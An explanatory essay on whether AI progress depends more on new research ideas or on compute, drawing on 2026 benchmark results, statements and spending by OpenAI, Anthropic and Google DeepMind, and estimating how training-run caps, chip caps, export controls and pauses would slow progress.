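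In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes replies that a model cannot acquire people's way of learning by imitating them, however long its context. A developer could still write a program that repeatedly gathers new data and retrains the model, but the learning would then come from the program, and Byrnes leaves open whether this would work. The disagreement is partly about how much learning a job requires. An assistant with good notes can remember a client's preferences, but it is less clear that it could learn a profession from notes.

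### Two advances that looked conceptual

The opposing argument is that many past advances in the field looked conceptual but were simple ideas, often old ones, that worked once researchers had enough compute. The transformer and the training behind reasoning models are good test cases because they are two of the largest advances in language models.

| | Transformer | Reasoning by reinforcement learning |
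|---|---|---|
| Main ingredients | Attention, 2014 | A standard reinforcement-learning method, 1992; step-by-step prompting, 2022 |
| First major result | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |
| Known compute | Eight chips for three and a half days | DeepSeek's R1: about 147,000 chip-hours, after 2.8 million for its base model |
| First major model from another developer | OpenAI's GPT, June 2018 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 |

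Attention lets a network weight other words by their relevance as it processes each word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added it to a recurrent translation system in 2014. Three years later, a team at Google removed the recurrent part and found that attention worked better without it. The best chips of 2014 were roughly half as fast as the team's, so the main training run would have taken about a week on them. The three-year wait was therefore due to researchers lacking the idea that attention might be enough, rather than to a shortage of compute. This supports both depth and independence.

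But the transformer's importance became clear only later. Patel suggested to Sutskever that researchers adopted the design widely only after it had worked well with increasing amounts of compute, and Sutskever agreed. This is consistent with the MIT comparison with LSTMs.

Reasoning models fit the opposing argument better. For most of the three decades after 1992, language models solved hard problems too rarely for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. Once models were good enough, the extra training took little compute. The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for R1 in the 2025 *Nature* version of its paper come to about 5% of those it used to pretrain the base model. That figure leaves out failed experiments, and OpenAI has not said how much compute o1's training took.

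The method also spread quickly. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model and a description of its own method four months later. Within days, a Berkeley project called TinyZero reproduced the effect on a number puzzle for less than $30. It started from models that Alibaba had pretrained, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, did not learn to reason.

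The field lacked the idea for the transformer, whereas reasoning mainly had to wait for a strong enough model. Neither advance took a new theory of intelligence. Each can be described in a paragraph, but that doesn't mean it was easy to find. Byrnes points out that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. The two cases, like Barnett's list of discoveries, also leave out the ideas that failed.

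### What the results of 2026 changed

The ARC-AGI-3 test addresses one of the sceptics' main complaints. It places a system in simple game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the new model scored 62.7% with standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

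Progress in mathematics was just as fast. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI later corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

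These results are strong evidence against the view that language models cannot learn unfamiliar rules or do original mathematics. More careful sceptics have counterarguments, some of which they made before the results came out. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that mathematics and Go are special because the rules are known. A proof checker can determine exactly what each step does, so a system can search without first learning how its world works. He thinks the field has hardly any examples of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it.

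Sutton's reply works for mathematics but less well for ARC-AGI-3, where working out the rules is the task. Better context management raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points without any change to the model. This suggests that notes can do some of what Sutton wants the weights to do, at least in a short game, though learning a job over several months is a much harder test.

Sutskever thinks scores rise faster than general ability because developers take inspiration from the tests when they choose what to train on. That could explain part of a jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel similarly argued that companies were making little use of AI outside coding because the models lacked necessary abilities, and that blaming slow adoption was an excuse. In September, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, disputed that Astra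 is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Byrnes proposed a harder test, in which AI must found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. None of the 2026 results comes close to testing that. But sceptics who adopt harder tests as models pass the old ones should say in advance which result would count. Byrnes at least names one, and he expected the question of how far language models can go to be settled quite soon.

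The scores also don't show how developers achieved them. Astra's success supports the depth part of the claim if it depends on a conceptual advance that OpenAI has kept secret, but counts against that part if OpenAI only scaled up and refined known methods.

Opinion among researchers doesn't settle the matter either. *OpenAI Will Never Build AGI*, a LessWrong post, calls the sceptical view "the expert consensus", citing a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The survey, reported in March 2025, had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. They answered before any of the results above, and it is unclear whether reinforcement learning on top of a language model counts as a current approach. Someone could also doubt that scaling is enough but expect ordinary refinements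 to supply the rest.

Some people who think AGI needs new ideas still don't expect a long wait. Byrnes guesses that AGI will take 5–25 years, and Patel expects it within a decade or two.

### Whether the missing ideas are cheap to find

Sutskever thinks ideas are probably the bottleneck now. In the 1990s, he told Patel, people had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. Compute has since grown so much that it may no longer be the obstacle. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and by his count no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. He still thinks that building the best possible system takes much more compute than proving an idea. His argument therefore suggests that researchers could keep proving new ideas without further growth in compute, though a deep cut might put them back in the position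 of the 1990s.

SSI is a bet on this view. It has raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but Sutskever says they use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI has raised. He also asked how SSI could tell which of 50 promising ideas was the next transformer without the compute to test them at scale. Sutskever answered that a company doing something truly different does not need the largest scale to prove it. He may be right, but he has a stake in the answer, and SSI has not yet published results that would test his claim.

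Google's work on continual learning shows that a published idea can still be far from proven. In December 2024, its researchers published a design called Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights while the main model stays frozen. In November 2025 they published Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly and others slowly. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But the versions they tested had 0.76 to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with perhaps a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The roboticist Chris Paxton wrote that HOPE was still far from useful on anything beyond toy tasks, according to the publication Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the idea was not new and probably just made the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that it was enough.

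Small experiments may be a particularly poor guide here, because there is some evidence that larger language models forget more. A method that prevents forgetting in a model of a billion parameters could therefore fail in one a thousand times larger. Javed also doubts that anyone could add his and Sutton's algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. To test the method on a leading language model, they would have to train a new one from scratch.

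## What the leading developers have said and done

Sutskever and Sutton both think AGI needs new ideas, and they run small companies based on that view. The developers with the most computing power take other views. OpenAI credits its fastest recent progress in pretraining mainly to long-term research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks clever new techniques matter little. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to require both more scale and new ideas. None of them appears to think research can succeed without large amounts of compute.

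### How to read what developers say

Nearly everyone who speaks for a developer has an interest in what people believe about AI progress. An executive raising money for data centres benefits if investors believe that progress depends mostly on compute, while one recruiting researchers benefits if they believe it depends mostly on ideas. A developer that wants a particular kind of regulation has a reason to describe progress in ways that support its case. Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest or when somebody independent has checked them. For example, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with private data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

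In a September essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In its filing for a stock-market listing, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic cautions that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over a misleading filing but hardly over an essay, so the filing is probably the better guide to Anthropic's plans.

Developers' spending is harder to fake than their statements. OpenAI used most of its R&D compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs, and Anthropic devoted about two-thirds of its compute in early 2026 to training, research and its own use of its models (see the spending figures above). A developer that believed the whole claim, that progress depends on long-run research more than on compute, would instead put its research money into people, give them modest hardware, and buy chips mainly to serve customers. Both companies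 evidently expect research to produce results and to need a lot of chips.

But R&D spending shows only what a little more compute is worth. If a developer spends $4 billion on experiments and $1 billion on researchers, and has judged the balance well, another $10 million would help it about equally whether it bought chips or hired people. That would be true whether losing most of its chips would cripple its research or only slow it, so nobody can infer the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from a single year's budget.

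### OpenAI on the need for more chips

Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, whose full headline ends with "Compute Rules All", covers remarks that Brockman, OpenAI's president, made at a conference in June 2026. In the reporter's paraphrase, he predicted that the developer with the most compute will win if models keep improving quickly, and at about the same pace at every leading developer. In that case research gives none of them a lasting advantage, and the winner is whoever can serve the most customers. That could be true even if every gain came from better algorithms, so the prediction doesn't show that Brockman thinks progress depends more on compute than on research.

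Brockman's remarks were also about customers. He expected demand for compute to exceed the world's supply, because only 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. He also had an investment to justify, since OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, much of it for data centres. His remarks explain why OpenAI wants chips but are almost no evidence about why its models improve.

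OpenAI's researchers have linked compute to research more directly. In 2025, Pachocki and his colleague Szymon Sidor described plans for models that would plan, reason and experiment for hours or days at a time, so that AI could take over parts of the research process in fields such as medicine and AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to build AI systems that can work on problems* reports that, according to the two researchers, this would take far more computing power than most users have today. The article gives this as the reason Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is willing to invest "trillions of dollars" in data centres. If OpenAI automates its own research in the same way, its research will depend more on compute than it does now.

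### OpenAI's record of its own pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed, held-out sample of the company's own code. Developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out. In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki treats this log-perplexity as the best single measure of progress because he thinks later training mostly draws out abilities a model already has.

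The table combines figures from OpenAI with one that Microsoft published in response. The probabilities assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
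| OpenAI model used on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" |

OpenAI's progress on this measure has been very uneven, with little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to Mowshowitz, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, scores were hugely higher by GPT-6.2, and the next internal model was further ahead still. He adds that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5. If so, size alone had already produced some of the improvement that smaller models reached later.

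Some of the unevenness may come from how OpenAI measured progress. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, and OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token covers 5% more text, a model that predicts the text as well as before will have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the change. An uncorrected series would understate progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later acceleration look sharper. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests that developers might need to measure loss per byte of text, which would avoid the problem.

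Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out data is small. The sample is also all code, so a developer that trains on more code will get a better score even if its models improve at little else. Developers have had strong commercial reasons to train on more code.

Even an accurate curve would not show what caused the improvement. With the exponent of roughly 1/20 from the scaling law for language models, and ignoring the floor, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute:

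$$\left(\frac{0.91}{0.76}\right)^{20} \approx 37$$

OpenAI could have achieved that with 37 times the training compute and the methods it used for GPT-4, with methods 37 times as efficient and the same compute, or with a sixfold gain in each. The figure of 37 is rough, because the exponent comes from other kinds of text and OpenAI does not know the floor for its own code. The timing doesn't distinguish between the two causes either, because OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, shortly before the acceleration. New chips and the results of earlier research may well have arrived together.

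### What OpenAI credits for the acceleration

In a footnote to the essay, OpenAI attributes the acceleration of 2026 "mostly to the outcomes of long term research and compute investments", and only a smaller part of it to automation.

Of the leading developers' statements, this one comes closest to the claim. It credits both research and compute without dividing the credit between them, although at first glance it seems to put long-run research ahead of everything else. It is also unclear whether "long term" describes only the research or the compute investments as well. OpenAI does not suggest that the research would have produced the same gains without the compute.

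The footnote is also much narrower than the claim. It explains why pretraining sped up in a single year, not what has driven progress since GPT-3.5, and it leaves out post-training and reasoning, which Mowshowitz thinks mattered far more until late 2025. A supporter of the claim can fairly cite it as evidence that patient research still produces gains at the largest scale. That lends some support to the parts of the claim about contribution and depth, but none to the part about independence.

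OpenAI's other explanations are vaguer. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits years of research and big bets in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A "bet" could be a new idea, a huge training run or both. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, summarised Pachocki's argument without mentioning compute: "With clever ideas, we can make this number smaller", and better models are better at finding clever ideas. But he was condensing a long essay into four short points, so the omission may mean little.

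OpenAI had reasons to prefer its explanation. The essay proposes shared limits based partly on log-perplexity, which make most sense if pretraining matters most. It also describes fully automated research, with no human oversight, as something to avoid. A company that holds that view might prefer not to credit automation with too much of its progress. But OpenAI volunteered that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

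### The predicted avalanche of ideas

Pachocki expects new ideas to arrive much faster. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics. When it upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another, including some that OpenAI's own researchers had long thought about. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning, and that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027.

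The comparison with mathematics is the weak point in this argument. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it or using a proof checker, but testing a new training method usually requires training a model. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments, but says it has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years".

The transformer supports his reply, since researchers had the chips to train it three years before it appeared. Reasoning models are a poorer example because researchers needed stronger base models first. An AI system that was good at spotting overlooked ideas might propose many designs as good as the transformer, but researchers would still need experiments to tell them apart from designs that fail in large models.

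Mowshowitz accepts that such a jump in deep learning is possible. He questions whether better prediction caused the jump in mathematics, since OpenAI's models were improving in many other ways at the same time. If post-training caused much of that jump, log-perplexity is a poor guide to when the avalanche might begin.

Pachocki's forecast fits only part of the claim. If he is right, progress will depend heavily on fundamental ideas, as the claim says, but finding them might take months instead of decades. AI systems running on large numbers of chips would produce most of them. A shortage of compute would then limit how many ideas those systems could explore, even if each idea took only a small experiment to test.

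### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei has held much the same view since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Patel asked him what he thought of scaling now that reinforcement learning had become so important. Amodei said he still held the hypothesis and had seen very little that conflicted with it. As he summarises it, cleverness and new methods don't matter very much, and only about seven things do.

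Compute is one of the seven factors. The others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as training grows, and two kinds of technique that keep the calculations numerically stable. Objectives of this kind include predicting the next token and rewarding a model for reaching a goal. Amodei reports that reinforcement learning now follows the same pattern as pretraining did, with performance rising steadily each time developers multiply the amount of training. He says this holds for a wide variety of tasks as well as mathematics contests.

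This list includes more algorithmic work than its name suggests, because better data, better objectives and more stable training all count as algorithmic progress. Amodei has also guessed that algorithms improve by about 4× a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, algorithms would account for nearly half (46%) of the growth in effective compute. But he rejects the depth part of the claim, the idea that AGI depends on a conceptual breakthrough.

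Patel asked Amodei about Sutton's objection that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed it is a real puzzle that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person encounters, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a model starts from random weights while a person is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Once trained, he said, models learn very well within a long context, and only the cost of inference limits its length.

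He also disagreed that the practice tasks show something is missing. He said Anthropic aims for a range of tasks wide enough for the model to generalise, and does not try to teach every skill separately, just as it does not show a model every possible sentence. He recalled that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised poorly, and that broad generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on much more varied text from the web.

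Amodei was 90% confident that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and his hunch was one or two years. Part of his doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He could be wrong about the sample-efficiency puzzle, and he runs a company whose value depends on present methods continuing to work. But he has stated the same view for nine years, much of that time before he had a company.

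### Whether Anthropic's purchases fit that view

Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more compute if compute is so important and AGI so near. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the largest technology companies, which were committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Amodei answered that buying too much compute could bankrupt a developer. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so a developer has to guess its future revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year on that assumption would go bankrupt if its revenue came to only $800 billion. His caution therefore reflects uncertainty about demand and isn't evidence that he doubts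 the value of compute. By the autumn, Anthropic had committed to far larger purchases.

Amodei gave a simplified example of a developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on research and training. Spending $70 billion on research and training instead would provide 1.4 times as much compute for them, but the model would improve only slightly because returns are logarithmic. With an exponent of 1/20, the model's loss would fall by less than 2%. Amodei suggested that the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

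Even a firm believer in compute therefore thinks that spending on talent can be better than buying more compute, at least once a developer is already spending $50 billion a year on research and training. He was defending Anthropic's relatively modest compute purchases at the time, which gave him a reason to stress diminishing returns. His argument also assumes that research needs many chips. He explained that if customers want more than the developer expected, they take up capacity that would have gone to research. In the extreme case, the developer is very profitable but has "no compute for research".

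### From scaling to AI that builds AI

By September 2026, Amodei was explaining progress differently. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, "driven primarily by AI’s growing ability to build the next generation of AI". This seems to put research ahead of raw scale, though he doesn't say that the research has become more conceptual or that it needs fewer chips. AI systems could speed up progress by making thousands of small improvements to the ingredients on his 2017 list.

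His explanation conflicts with OpenAI's, because he was writing about the whole industry and OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of its own acceleration. Some of the difference may come from what each company measures. OpenAI's footnote is about pretraining, but METR's finding that AI help probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration rests partly on benchmarks, which also reflect post-training. AI assistants may have sped up post-training first, since its experiments are often quicker. AI help may also have mattered more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

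Each explanation suits the policy its author recommends. Amodei wants the industry to slow down partly because he fears that AI research could become self-sustaining, while Pachocki wants limits tied to a measure of pretraining. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports Amodei, but no independent party has published a similar assessment of OpenAI.

Amodei's proposals suggest that he thinks both research and compute matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recommends speed limits to prevent fully self-sustaining AI research and wants the United States to keep the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. He would have much less reason to support those controls if he thought research could easily replace compute.

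### What Anthropic's redactions suggest

Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's assessment is itself evidence. According to METR, the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said the company redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

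If Anthropic's advantage lay entirely in owning more chips, a roadmap describing it would not help a rival that lacked them. McCandlish's explanation therefore implies that at least part of the speed-up comes from knowledge that others could copy. This supports the part of the claim about contribution, and it also means that the knowledge could leak.

But the rivals most likely to use the information already have large data centres. A better way to run thousands of AI research assistants would help OpenAI or Google a great deal but a university laboratory very little. The information might even be about compute, such as how best to divide it between experiments and AI assistants. McCandlish's reasoning could therefore hold even if research needs enormous amounts of compute, as long as several companies have that much.

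The most relevant evidence on independence may have been redacted. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which presumably covered compute for experiments. Anthropic also had a commercial motive for secrecy, since it was about to sell shares. The public cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures, showing that a developer can reveal its pace without revealing its methods. Competitors can learn from the figures that a model scored 0.76, but not how to match it. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish comparable figures, but he acknowledges that securities law may prevent this for now, because Anthropic is in a quiet period after its share sale until 14 December.

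### Hassabis on scaling and missing breakthroughs

Hassabis gives new ideas more weight than Amodei does. On Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025, he said that about half of the company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. He has suggested in interviews that AGI may still require one or two major breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning, though he allows that scaling alone might be enough.

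The even division of effort shows that Hassabis considers both halves worth funding, but either could have produced most of the gains. Google's published work fits his account. Titans and Nested Learning are attempts at continual learning, one of the missing pieces.

Hassabis has also been the clearest of the three about whether research can advance independently of compute. In early 2026, when chips were scarce, he said the shortage held back research as well as products, because researchers need a lot of chips to see whether a new idea works at a large enough scale. He therefore thinks that AGI may need new ideas and that showing they work takes a lot of compute. He gave these interviews before most of the results of 2026, which may have changed his mind about how much is still missing for AGI.

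### The positions compared

The three developers disagree most about depth. They have said little about independence, but their statements on it agree, and their spending is consistent with those statements.

| Developer | Contribution | Independence | Depth | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credits long-term research and compute for the 2026 acceleration, without a split | Does not support it: deep learning relies on experiments, and long-running AI research needs more compute | Partly supports it: expects fundamental advances, though some may be simple and quick to find | August 2025, November 2026 | The Decoder; OpenAI |
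| Anthropic | Mixed: compute and data matter most, but AI's help with research drives the recent speed-up | No direct statement found, but Amodei treats compute for research as scarce | Rejects it: new methods matter little | February and September 2026 | Patel; Amodei |
| Google DeepMind | No estimate found, but divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation | Rejects it: testing new ideas takes many chips | Partly supports it: one or two breakthroughs may be missing | December 2025 to early 2026 | Interviews with Hassabis |

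## What a limit on compute would and would not slow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat compute as necessary for their research, so a limit on compute should slow research as well as training. How much it would slow each depends on the kind of limit.

| Limit | Final training runs | Experiments | Running finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of a training run | None above the cap | Unaffected, except trials above the cap | Unaffected |
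| Cap on the chips a developer holds | Fewer or smaller | Fewer | Fewer copies and customers |
| Export controls | Fewer or smaller in the targeted country, unless its developers can rent or smuggle chips | Fewer, with the same exception | Less affected, since weaker chips will often do |
| Pause in training | None for the models it covers | May continue on other models | Usually continues |

A developer with too few chips has to choose what to give up. It might cut experiments to protect its next big model, for example, which would slow the research behind later models. By contrast, a cap on the size of training runs leaves the developer with all its chips, so it can use those a larger run would have needed for experiments, generating synthetic data or running AI research assistants.

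The effect of such a cap also depends on what it counts. If it counts only pretraining, a developer can move its effort to reinforcement learning. Even a cap on all training would not prevent some gains. For example, better context management raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training.

### How fast a cap wears out

Suppose a rule limits every training run to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a developer wants a model as good as one that would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods. Its methods have to become ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years this takes is:

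$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

The table uses three of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. For comparison, it shows how long the same improvement would take if training compute kept growing 5× a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time with the cap | Time without the cap | Pace with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 41% |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 0.7 years | 53% |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 63% |

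The percentages in the last column are the algorithms' shares of progress calculated earlier. If the cap doesn't affect research, progress continues at the pace that algorithms alone provided. A cap would therefore slow progress substantially even if algorithms contribute more than half of it, but it would delay a given capability by only a few months to about a year for each factor of ten in compute.

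The 16× figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it measures catch-up progress. If the cap applies to everyone and nobody has yet trained a model with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, developers have no such model to imitate. The figure is more relevant if a few developers trained larger models before the rule took effect.

A lower cap would delay progress longer. Forethought discusses a proposed international treaty that would limit training runs to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If better methods made training 3× more efficient each year, developers under that limit would need 4.2 years to match a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The treaty's drafters assume the same 3× rate, which is one reason they also want to ban some algorithmic research.

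Regulators could instead lower the cap each year to keep capabilities level. To offset efficiency gains of 3× a year, a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> within five years, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Far more organisations can afford a training run of that size, so inspectors would have to watch many more data centres.

### If the limit slows research too

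These times assume that methods keep improving at their old rate, which a cap on chips would probably reduce. In the production function used earlier, a tenfold cut in experiment compute with the same staff slows research to 18–43% of its old pace, depending on how easily researchers can replace compute. If efficiency had been improving 3× a year, the tenfold gain would then take 5 to 12 years instead of 2.1. If AI systems did all the research and the chips they run on were also cut tenfold, it would take 21 years.

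Those figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the elasticity of substitution and a tenfold cut is severe. But they show that a chip cap could last several times as long as a cap on run size, even if both permit the same largest run.

A cap on run size could even speed up some research. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. If those models stop growing while developers keep buying chips, each developer can run more of these experiments every year. Methods that work at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might then improve faster, though researchers could not test ideas that work only in larger runs.

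A cap on compute would stay effective for longer than past efficiency gains suggest, because part of those gains came from applying the same methods at larger scales. According to Forethought, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. A tenfold gain, which takes 3.3 doublings, would therefore take 3.6 years instead of 1.9. Without the switch to transformers, the time needed would have been far longer.

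Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, so the case for also banning research is weaker. This seems broadly right, but the 13-month figure may not apply to a cap set today. It comes from models trained with a hundred million times less compute than a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and researchers may still have many methods left to find that work at the larger scale.

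Sanderson and colleagues are less optimistic about hardware limits, which they expect to slow progress but not prevent it. The two conclusions are compatible because even a doubling time of 13 months would eventually make a fixed cap ineffective, though it would give regulators more time to revise the cap.

### Who gains when methods improve

Better methods help everyone who can use them, including developers at the cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The same advances let someone with a large budget train a much better classifier.

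Their model writes performance as a function of spending:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*<sub>h</sub> converts that money into operations, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve *f*<sub>h</sub> and better algorithms improve *f*<sub>a</sub>. Suppose one developer can afford 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and another 10<sup>24</sup>, and neither increases its budget. If efficiency triples each year, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present performance after 4.2 years, but the larger one is still ahead because it has also become a hundred times as efficient by then.

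Pilz and colleagues infer that the largest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will be able to copy them later. Governments can use the time in between to prepare defences. The leaders' actual advantage may be larger than in the simple model, because they have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods secret.

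Some dangerous capabilities may not follow this pattern. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, which is below every cap under discussion. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop weapons.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks if further improvement stops being useful, as it did for recognising handwritten digits. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, in its policy brief on *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (MIT IDE, 2026), expects the advantage to shrink more generally. Each additional dollar of compute improves a model less, so models trained on modest budgets should approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues accept that this could happen if returns diminish quickly, but note that a small advantage can still be worth a great deal where people compete directly, as in financial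 trading.

A cap on run size would speed up this convergence. The leader would have to stop at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while a developer now at 10<sup>25</sup> whose training runs grow 5× a year would reach the cap in about 17 months. The frontier would then move more slowly, but more developers would share it, so governments would have less time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread.

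Better methods would also increase what a developer could gain by breaking the cap. Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains make large training runs more rewarding, and so generally raise spending on compute. It expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model to work at the largest scales too, so they also help the owners of the biggest data centres. Some commentators had concluded that developers would need fewer chips, because DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Epoch AI allows that spending could fall if people stop finding valuable new uses for AI, as spending on computers fell relative to the economy after 2000.

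### Whether a pause only stores up progress

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would create a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that developers would put to work as soon as the pause ended. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. Progress would then resume with a jump, leaving people less time to study each new level of capability than if models had improved steadily.

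Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years. If chip supplies would have let runs grow 5× a year, developers can make them 25 times larger when the freeze ends. If methods improved 3× a year during the freeze, the new runs are also nine times as efficient. Effective compute then jumps 225-fold at once.

That is a very large jump, but it only takes developers to where they would have been without the freeze, and the world has still had two years without those models. Developers would end up further ahead only if the freeze sped up research or chip production. It could speed up research if they moved chips from training to experiments, which makes a freeze on training alone riskier than one that also limits chips.

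The jump could also be much smaller than 225. A long freeze would give companies less reason to buy AI chips, because they would expect to use them less. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. A much larger training run would be difficult, because coordinating more chips creates new bottlenecks and developers would have had no practice at intermediate sizes. If the best methods depend on scale, researchers could not have perfected them during the freeze.

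How much these replies help depends on why companies buy chips. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to run models for customers. A freeze on training would leave that demand in place, so companies would keep buying chips that they could later switch to training. A cap on chips would prevent most of this build-up.

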